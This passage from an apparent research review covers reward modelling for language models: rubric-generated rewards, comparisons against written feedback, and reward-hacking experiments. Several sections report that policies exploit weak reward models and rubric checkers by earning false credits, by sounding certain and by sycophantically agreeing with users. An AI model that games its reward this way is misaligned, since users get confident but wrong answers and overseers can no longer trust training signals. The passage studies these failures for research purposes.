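Experts' time is the main expense. In *PRBench* (2025), for example, finance and law professionals wrote the criteria for every prompt and weighted each from −10 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a model could do this work. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had already written rubrics. In the rubric conditions below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score, because this had worked better than adding up fixed weights. The table shows how the trained policies did on 1,000 other conversations.

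| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given good reference answers wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the physicians'. This is impressive because physicians also wrote the test's rubrics, which should favor policies trained on physicians' criteria. But the reference answers supplied much of the expertise, and the score dropped by 3.9 points without them.

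Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write criteria from the prompt alone, usually four to six per prompt. Seven language models then judged the pairs with their own criteria and with the experts'. Accuracy was 47–60% with the models' criteria and 73–85% with the experts', and each model improved by 22 to 28 points.

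Extra computation didn't close the gap. When Gemini 3 Flash generated up to 32 rubrics, its accuracy stayed near 57%, while two human criteria per prompt were enough to reach 75.4%. One prompt asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query to another format. The human rubric required the answer to say that this is impossible, but the model's rubric required particular software libraries, so it favored an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

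The researchers chose pairs that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so the gap on ordinary pairs is probably smaller. They report that 54–76% of the criteria from five rubric-writing methods matched no human criterion. Some of those criteria may still be valid, since two people would also write different lists, but the verdicts were better with human criteria, which suggests that the models' lists often left out what mattered. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly reports that generated medical rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria in human ones.

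These results are consistent with each other if models are good at applying criteria and at extracting them from a correct answer, but worse at anticipating what a prompt requires. Comments could help with that because they describe mistakes in real answers. The RLBFF experiments don't show how much the human feedback contributed, because Wang and colleagues didn't train a reward model on criteria that DeepSeek-V3 had written without the comments.

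In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to preserve more of the detail in comments. A language model reads experts' comments on particular passages and writes a rubric, specifying when each criterion applies and giving examples. It then uses the rubric to predict the experts' comments on other passages, compares its predictions with the real comments, and revises the criteria that led to wrong predictions.

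Across nine tasks, the predictions averaged 4.93 out of 10 with the final rubric and 2.90 without one. Most of the improvement came from tasks where a language model had generated the comments from a known rubric. On the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, the scores rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 and from 7.98 to 8.71. The researchers used the rubrics to revise drafts and did not train a reward model with them.

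### Learning to write criteria from preferences

Preferences can also teach a model which criteria are useful. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model write criteria that distinguish a preferred answer from a rejected one, and keeps them only if they lead to the annotator's verdict. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewards a model for writing rubrics that rank the preferred report higher. EnGRICH's keypoints come from a similar process, but are used to grade critiques instead of answers. This kind of training can make rubrics too strict. In *C2* (2026), the number of overly demanding rubrics rose from 10 to 15 out of 80.

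*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward model to write criteria and apply them. Developers supply one or two general criteria for each kind of task, such as usefulness for chat. The model reads a prompt and one answer, adds one to three criteria of its own, and gives the answer an overall score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no on each criterion.

During training, the model judges both answers in a preference pair several times. A judgement of the preferred answer receives a reward only if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and the reward is larger if the gap is more than 2 points. For example, if the rejected answer averages 5.2, a judgement that gives the preferred answer 8.2 receives 1.4, while one that gives it 4.3 receives nothing. Judgements of the rejected answer are likewise rewarded only if they score it below the preferred answer's average.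 Because the rewards depend on these comparisons, nobody has to supply absolute scores.

The researchers trained Bradley-Terry models on the same data for comparison.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
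| Bradley-Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

The model that uses criteria has its largest lead on the Hard split, as in the RLBFF comparison. But the untrained models, which write a short explanation before scoring, also beat the Bradley-Terry models on RM-Bench, so part of the lead comes from reasoning in words. In a separate test on RewardBench, the score was 80.4% with only the developers' criteria, 81.2% with only the criteria the model learned, and 81.4% with both. The learned criteria seem to add about a point there.

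The 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM model also chose better answers from a weak policy than the Bradley-Terry model did. When each picked the best of eight answers from Qwen3-4B, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 20.0% with PaTaRM and 14.7% with Bradley-Terry. With answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, both win rates were 59.9%.

PaTaRM can judge two answers to the same prompt by different criteria. In a published example about cleaning a showerhead, it scored both answers for usefulness, simplicity and safety, but scored only the rejected one for comprehensiveness, giving it 4 out of 10. A policy's reward could therefore depend partly on which criteria PaTaRM happens to generate. Writing the rubric from the prompt alone avoids this problem.

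### What laboratories report

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the DeepSeek-GRM reward model generates its own criteria and weights for a prompt before scoring the answers from 1 to 10. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for information and write long answers with citations, uses a weighted rubric for each question. Its judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, which keeps the partly met cases that RLBFF discards.

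## Testing whether richer feedback makes reward models more accurate

Few of the results so far isolate the effect of feedback format, because something else usually changed with it. Wu's completeness model got 70.9% of held-out pairs right and the preference model 57.2%, but the two models predicted different things. RLBFF trained both of its reward models on the same prompts and answers, but only one received a criterion at test time. EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by about 3 points with the help of labels from a much stronger model.

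Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report an even less controlled comparison in *WildReward*. They collected 186,000 chatbot answers that users had reacted to in their next message, and had a language model sort the reactions into four levels of satisfaction. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict these levels, scored 69.7% on the Hard split of RM-Bench, while eight models trained on preferences scored between 42.1% and 62.8%. On RewardBench, seven of those eight outscored it. But the WildReward model started from Qwen3, while most of the others started from older models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Its higher score on RM-Bench could come from the users' reactions, the amount of data or the newer base model.

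### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair test uses the same prompts, answers, base model and prediction target for both reward models, and gives both groups of annotators the same amount of time or money. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) adds two conditions. First, annotators should produce each kind of label directly, because converting one kind into another loses information. If two answers both get 3 out of 5, for example, the ratings don't show which one the annotator would choose. Second, the labels have to be good enough for a difference to show, because with noisy labels a good format and a bad one can look equally poor. Models trained on several older datasets scored 60% or less on RewardBench's Chat Hard questions, while a similar model trained on cleaner ratings scored over 80%.

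Researchers often compare types of feedback using equal numbers of labels instead of equal labeling time, and this can reverse a result. In the summarization study by Scheurer and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy rose from 67.2% with 1,000 comparisons to 73.4% with 5,000. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, 3,000 would give about 71.4%. Suppose 1,000 labels of a richer kind give 70%, and each takes three times as long as a comparison. The richer labels would then give higher accuracy than 1,000 comparisons, but lower accuracy than the 3,000 comparisons annotators could make in the same time.

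| What the test holds equal | Richer labels | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 1,000 labels, 70.0% | 1,000 labels, 67.2% |
| Annotators' time | 1,000 labels, 70.0% | 3,000 labels, 71.4% |

Comparing formats on equal numbers of training pairs can also be unfair to the richer format. CH-Wang's annotators produced material for about ten pairs in little more time than one comparison took, so matching the number of pairs leaves out most of what they supplied. None of the experiments below measures accuracy against the time annotators spent.

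### Ratings, comparisons and reasons for the same answers

Wang and Bukharin's 2024 study came closest to a matched test. For each prompt, three to five annotators read two answers and rated each on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in about 100 words.

The researchers trained three kinds of reward model, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The first kind predicts the ratings. The second is a Bradley-Terry model trained on the comparisons, with three versions of the loss that treat the strength of a preference, m (from 1 to 3), differently. The ordinary loss does not use m, the margin loss trains the model to score the preferred answer more than m points above the other, and the scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m. The third kind reads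 both answers and writes a verdict, with or without an explanation before it.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
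| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons (scaled) | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Explanation and verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

Extrapolation exaggerates the change that the second training stage made to the model's parameters. The resulting model led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024, but newer reward models have passed it.

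Ratings and comparisons did about equally well when the Bradley-Terry model used preference strength well. If each test pair is treated as an independent trial, each overall score has a margin of error of about ±1 point, so 93.0 and 92.7 are effectively the same. The margin loss probably failed because it penalizes correct but modest predictions. If annotators call an answer much better and the model scores it 1 higher than the other answer, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13.

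The five-attribute result is discouraging for category scores, because the model did no better than one trained on helpfulness alone, even with weights fitted to the test. To combine the five predictions into one number, the researchers tried weights from −1 to 1 for each attribute and kept the combination that did best on RewardBench itself. One of the combinations they tried counted only helpfulness. However, these scores rate whole answers and don't locate errors as Wu's labels did.

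Combining ratings and comparisons gave the best results, and the two seem to carry different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Using pairs derived from the ratings for the second stage of training gave a score of 92.9, compared with 93.7 for real comparisons. But rating both answers just beforehand may have improved the annotators' comparisons.

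How the researchers cleaned the data mattered as much as the format. They kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair of answers and dropped pairs where those three still disagreed widely or averaged out to a tie, which left 6,766 training pairs. When they instead kept all the judgements and the pairs with wide disagreement, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.3.

The ratings and comparisons were not fully matched, because the ratings covered both answers to about 10,000 prompts, while the comparisons covered only the pairs left after cleaning. The researchers also chose each model's learning rate and final version by its RewardBench score, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

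### Why written reasons did not help

The model trained on explanations scored 88.1, while the model trained on verdicts alone scored 90.0. About three quarters of that gap comes from the reasoning questions. On Chat Hard, which is closest to what the annotators were explaining, the model trained on explanations scored 2.2 points higher. Its overall score was also higher than that of the base model, which scored 84.0 when asked to judge the pairs without further training. Using up to three people's explanations per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, so the content of the explanations helped somewhat.

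Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out for itself why an answer is better, and that this is more effective than relying on human explanations. They warn that a larger dataset or clearer instructions to annotators could change the result. Their annotators had little guidance on how to write an explanation, and fewer than half of the sentences stating a preference contained the word "because".

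The training method is another likely cause. The model learned to imitate the explanations word by word, and the loss counted each word equally, so the word naming the better answer was only one of about 100 in each explanation that the model had to get right. EnGRICH avoids this problem by rewarding a critique's points instead of its wording, and it did better than imitation in Li's experiments. The 2024 result is therefore good evidence against imitating a few thousand loosely written explanations, but weak evidence against using explanations in general.

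### Attribute scores for images

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested category scores on AI images generated from written prompts. Each of the roughly 5,000 images had ratings from nine people, who scored their satisfaction with it from 1 to 4. One reward model predicted the average rating directly from the image and prompt. The others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or showed the objects in the prompt, and combined these predictions into an overall score.

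The direct model predicted people's ratings better from the same number of images. Its advantage was larger when the budget was held equal, because each attribute counted as an additional label to pay for.

However, the attributes were labeled by other AI models rather than people, and their labels for "captivating" may differ from a person's. The design also puts the attribute models at a disadvantage, since their second stage receives only the attribute scores and not the image. If people care about something that isn't among the twelve attributes, such as whether a face looks friendly, the model can't use it.

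The gap nearly vanished when people compared the newly generated images that each of the two reward models scored highest. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's 24.9%, and were unsure the other 49.5%. When asked which image was funnier, they were unsure 98.6% of the time, so money spent collecting feedback on some attributes would have been wasted.

In these comparisons, an overall judgement took 52.7 seconds on average. Judgements of eight separate attributes took between 12.8 and 56.1 seconds each, or 186 seconds in total, about as long as 3.5 overall judgements. Collins and colleagues had assumed that each attribute uses as much of the budget as an overall score, so their budget comparison was probably biased against attributes, though not by enough to reverse its result.

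In a second experiment, the researchers set the target themselves, using a fixed rule that classed an image as good or bad by checking whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. This time, a reward model trained on those three attributes beat the direct model. Adding the other image attributes made little difference, and training only on attributes that the rule ignored greatly reduced accuracy. The same AI-supplied labels both defined the target and trained the reward model, so they were correct by construction. The two experiments suggest that category scores help when a developer knows what people's judgements depend on, which is a reason to take categories from annotators' own comments, as CH-Wang and colleagues did.

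### Six kinds of feedback in simulated control

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more formats than anyone else here, but without people or language models. Their policies controlled simulated robots and cars in ten environments where the true reward is known. A program used the true reward, or a policy that was already expert at the task, to generate 10,000 labels of each of six kinds:

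- ratings from 1 to 10 of a short stretch of behavior
- comparisons of two stretches
- demonstrations by the expert policy
- corrections, in which the expert policy does better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and then trained a policy against it. Across the environments, other kinds of feedback worked as well as or better than comparisons of behavior. The two kinds based on groups of situations generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations produced the best one in an environment where the robot has to swim. When the researchers added random errors to the labels, performance also dropped least with descriptions and more with ratings and comparisons.

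Descriptions did well partly because of how the program generated them. A comparison provides at most one bit about two stretches of up to 50 steps, whereas a simulated description provides a number very close to the true reward for a single step. Ten thousand such descriptions amount to a rough copy of the reward function. A person can say that a robot shouldn't lean forward, but can't put an accurate number on thousands of groups of joint angles. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people would be difficult.

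They also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. This combination matched the best individual model in one environment, but in another it did no better than the six models did on average, and sometimes did worse.

### What comparisons and comments can reveal in principle

Two theoretical results seem to disagree about which kind of feedback is more informative. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, favor comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that only the weights are unknown. Each label then rules out some of the possible weights:

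w₁ × Δ₁ + w₂ × Δ₂ + … ≥ 0

Here Δ₁ is how much more of the first feature the better behavior has than the worse one, and w₁ is that feature's weight.

Suppose an answer's quality depends only on how many errors and padding sentences it contains. A correction that removes one error shows that errors lower quality, and a correction that removes one padding sentence shows that padding does too. Together, the corrections leave a quarter of all possible combinations of weights on the two flaws, but they don't show which flaw is worse. If an annotator then prefers an answer with two padding sentences to one with a single error, an error must be at least twice as bad as a padding sentence, which leaves only about 7% of all possible combinations.

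Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible weights than unlimited corrections, demonstrations or emergency stops. They explain that a comparison can pair any two behaviors, while a correction has to start from the same situation as the behavior it corrects.

This reason doesn't apply to most RLHF. For a language model, the starting situation is the prompt, and annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons are restricted in the same way as the corrections in the proof, so the proof doesn't show that they have an advantage. Comparisons can still be more useful in practice if annotators' corrections only remove flaws and never trade one flaw against another, as in the example.

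The proof also assumes an annotator who never makes mistakes. With only five labels of each kind, the ranking changed, and demonstrations narrowed down the possible weights the most, because each one implies that the expert's action was at least as good as every alternative. That experiment counted labels, not the time needed to produce them. The results also depended on which cases the labels covered. In a maze with lava, emergency stops did better than randomly chosen comparisons, because people stop a robot just before it enters the lava, while two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch it.

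Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) argue for language feedback in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (first published as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*). They study a learner that tries something, reads a comment on it and tries again. In their clearest example, a solution has L steps, and each step has S options, only one of which is right. The table shows how the difficulty of learning grows under each kind of feedback, with values for 5 steps of 10 options each, ignoring constant factors.

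| Feedback on each attempt | Growth | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

This table uses a measure called the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt could still reveal something about the reward that comments on the earlier ones left open. Xu and colleagues propose an algorithm with a guaranteed limit on total losses that grows with the square root of this number. They also prove that, by this measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards, as long as the comments can distinguish any two explanations that imply different rewards.

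The exponential advantage is over a reward that only indicates whether the whole solution is right. Comparisons can do much better than such a reward if the annotator prefers the solution with more correct steps. A learner could change one step at a time and keep whichever version the annotator preferred. Finding the right option for a step would take at most 9 comparisons, or 45 for all five steps, which is about as many rounds of feedback as a learner would need if told the location of the first mistake. The exponential gap would disappear, though corrections would still be about nine times as efficient.

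The guarantees depend on three assumptions. First, the learner must be able to compute the reward that each possible explanation of the task implies, and one of those explanations must be correct. Second, it must be able to check whether an explanation is consistent with a comment. Third, comments must be unbiased, meaning that on average no explanation fits them better than the true one. Human annotators can easily break the third assumption. If an annotator overlooks the false temperature in answer A and says that the first mistake is the sentence about 1953, a learner that interprets this literally will treat the temperature as correct. Using the comment as evidence only about the 1953 sentence would be safer, but the learner would then learn less from each comment.

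*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) relaxes this requirement. Its method tests the information it extracts from a comment before relying on it. In a film recommendation task, it succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts, compared with at most 42% for methods that only prompt a language model. When it could reliably detect which information was false, it also handled corrupted information better than a method that keeps everything it extracts.

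The two theories are compatible because Larian's theorem concerns what remains unknown after every possible label has been collected, while Xu's concerns how quickly a learner reaches that point. Developers never have every possible label, so Xu's theorem is closer to their problem. But neither theory accounts for the time a person takes to write a comment, and neither covers a reward model that must generalize from labelled answers to new ones.

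### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

These comparisons would matter less if a reward model's accuracy were only weakly related to the quality of the resulting policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with quite different benchmark scores could produce equally good policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy produced very different policies.

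The experiment compared two generative reward models: RRM-32B, which its developers had trained to judge answers, and Qwen3-14B, a general language model without such training. A third model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a reference explanation for each test pair and checked whether the reward models' critiques gave the same main reasons. For pairs from HelpSteer3, the reference explanation summarized the annotators' comments.

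| Test | Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | Accuracy | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | Right verdicts with unsound reasons | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | Accuracy | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| PPE, human preferences | Right verdicts with unsound reasons | 36.9% | 62.4% |

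The researchers then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained against the Qwen3-14B reward model kept improving on independent benchmarks, while the other policy's benchmark performance collapsed.

Across seven reward models, accuracy on the three tests correlated with the quality of the policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of pairs with both a right verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures depend heavily on RRM-32B. Recalculated from the published scores of the other six models, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for right verdicts with sound reasons. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to policy quality for those six models but a very poor one for RRM-32B, where checking the reasons would have given a warning.

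Lai and colleagues also trained their own reward models, rewarding them either for any correct verdict or only for correct verdicts supported by sound reasons. The last column of the table shows the policy's average score on eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

| Reward model | Training | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Right verdict and sound reasons | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
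| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Compared with training on verdicts alone, supervising the reasons raised the reward models' accuracy by less than a point but the policies' scores by more than 2 points. Measuring only accuracy on these pairs would have missed most of the benefit. However, with the smaller reward model, the policy's score for following precise instructions fell from 30.3 to 26.9. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the reference explanations, with only the correct verdict as guidance, so the result is stronger evidence for supervising reasons in general than for paying people to write them.

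Other experiments also found only a loose link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. In Metz's simulations, some reward models that closely matched the true reward produced mediocre policies, while policies in a humanoid robot environment came close to expert performance despite a weaker match. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy on Arena Hard, and that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on individual users' preferences to strengthen this link. Its scores correlate with the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO better than other benchmarks' scores do.

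The training algorithm can matter more than the reward model's format or accuracy. Wang and Bukharin used their best reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench, to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separately with PPO and REINFORCE. The policy scored 55.7 on Arena Hard before training, 58.6 after PPO, and 85.0 after REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt.

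## Testing whether richer rewards are harder to game

Developers test for reward hacking by training a policy against the reward and having a stronger independent judge score the policy's answers at regular intervals. One reward is harder to game than another if the policy reaches higher quality before over-optimization begins or loses less quality afterwards.

### How reward and quality come apart

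This test follows the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

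The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's drift from the starting model, these formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain as d grows. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score then peaks at 1.25, when d is 2.5 and N is about 1,400. Halving β would double the peak score. Richer labels could therefore help by lowering β, even if they left α unchanged.

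More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, while training four times on the same ones made no difference. The drift penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve quality for the same amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

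The fall in quality suggests that the reward model makes systematic errors as well as random ones, and that the policy moves towards them. If the errors were only random noise, the reward would overstate the improvement, but quality would keep rising. If the noise varied as much as quality does, for instance, about half of each gain in reward would be real.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory can also be used to set a limit on how far the policy drifts, measured in KL divergence. The limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units. Setting it lower wastes some of the data, and setting it higher risks over-optimization.

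Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well. Lai and colleagues' experiment, in which two equally accurate reward models produced very different policies, suggests that this doesn't hold across feedback formats. Comparing formats therefore probably requires training policies with each one.

### Weaknesses that preference-trained models still have

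A policy can only exploit errors that the reward model makes, so another approach is to look for those errors directly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this for five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which shows how well models trained on comparisons can ignore style.

To test for length bias, they gave the models a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, an incorrect solution of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The wordy versions averaged 477 words and the others under 190. An unbiased model would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was short or wordy. The oldest of the five models favored long solutions. Several newer ones had the opposite bias, choosing the incorrect solution more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had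 curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Even a wrong answer scored higher without a caveat than with one. A policy trained against these models could raise its reward by sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

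To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Some of these biases have a cheap remedy. The researchers average the reward model's internal states over hedged answers and over plain ones, and the difference between the averages gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from the internal state h before the model calculates its score:

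corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

Corrections of this kind reduced the biases about length and doubt, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of the original 70.1%. The method failed on sycophancy because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with those who were mistaken.

So developers don't need richer labels to stop a reward model from penalizing caveats. Written feedback seems more promising for sycophancy, since an annotator can explain that an answer is wrong because it repeats the user's mistake. But Fein and colleagues tested only reward models trained on preferences, so their results don't show whether such comments would help.

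### Written gradings compared with bare scores

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compared reward models trained on an expert's written gradings with one trained only on the expert's scores. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer, considered what score it deserved, and then scored it from 0 to 100.

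The reward model started as a copy of the policy and learned to reproduce the expert's gradings, including the scores. After every few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the expert graded a fresh batch of the policy's answers and the reward model trained on those too. To measure success, Ye and Benton also trained a policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then calculated how much of that gain each cheaper method achieved:

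gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (best achievable score − starting score)

| How the reward model used the expert's feedback | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric in its prompt, based on the gradings | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Training on a small set of gradings | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
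| Training on a large set of gradings | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics in the prompt helped with the stories, but further rounds of feedback added little. Including a few complete gradings as examples in the prompt mostly didn't help, although two examples per story topic recovered about 35%. For the plans, no kind of prompt did better than a reward model without feedback.

In the story setting, Ye and Benton also trained a scalar reward model on as many gradings as the largest written set, but used only the scores. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert on the policy's current answers, but agreement fell again as the policy changed. With the written gradings, the policy could train for 800 steps between updates.

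This is the most direct evidence that written feedback can make a reward harder to game, but the two reward models differed in more than their data. One wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other predicted a number from its last internal state. The reasoning could have made the first model more robust. A fairer comparison would include a reward model that writes gradings but is trained only on the expert's scores. The experiments on rewarding critiques had a similar control, and in those experiments the human critiques added only a few points of accuracy.

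Ye and Benton tested written feedback without scores. They gave the reward model the expert's critique while it graded an answer, then trained it to write the same grading without the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the model was also given the expert's score. Developers may therefore not need scores from people who have already explained their judgement, but the result doesn't show whether the explanations or the reasoning caused the robustness.

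The experiment also had no reward model trained on pairwise preferences. Scores and preferences both omit the reasons for a judgement, so a Bradley-Terry model might have failed in the same way as the scalar model, but this is a guess.

Each method had only one or two training runs, and results varied noticeably between runs that differed only in random seed. The expert was a language model, Claude, which was used both to train the reward model and to judge the policy. Recovering 100% of the gap therefore means that the policy scores as well with Claude as one trained directly on Claude's scores. When direct training on those scores went on too long, the policy's outputs lost their variety, and the researchers stopped the run by hand.

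Collecting new feedback during training mattered as well as making it detailed. When Ye and Benton trained new story policies from scratch, reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round model, trained only on feedback on the original policy's stories, did not. Repeated grading would take people a lot of time. The smallest version for stories used 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps. Scheurer's annotators needed three minutes to comment on a short summary. At that rate, the first batch alone would take about 150 hours, and probably longer because these stories ran to 1,000 words.

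### When the checker makes mistakes

A rubric-based reward depends on a language model that checks which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy exploits this checker's mistakes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

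Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the checker now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose an answer about boiling water newly earns credit for naming lower air pressure as the cause (weight 1.0) and for explaining the role of vapour pressure (weight 0.7). If the answer mentions vapour pressure without explaining its role, and all three judges reject that credit, the rate is 0.7 / 1.7, or 41%.

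| Checker | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the checker more than before. A checker that makes random mistakes will keep granting some false credits, and these become a larger share of the total once genuine improvements run out. But with the weak checker, the training reward also kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off.

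HealthBench scores confirmed that quality suffered with the weak checker. The policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 steps, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong checker, it ended at 31.6%, close to its peak. Using a larger policy didn't solve the problem, since the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The false credits fall into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented.

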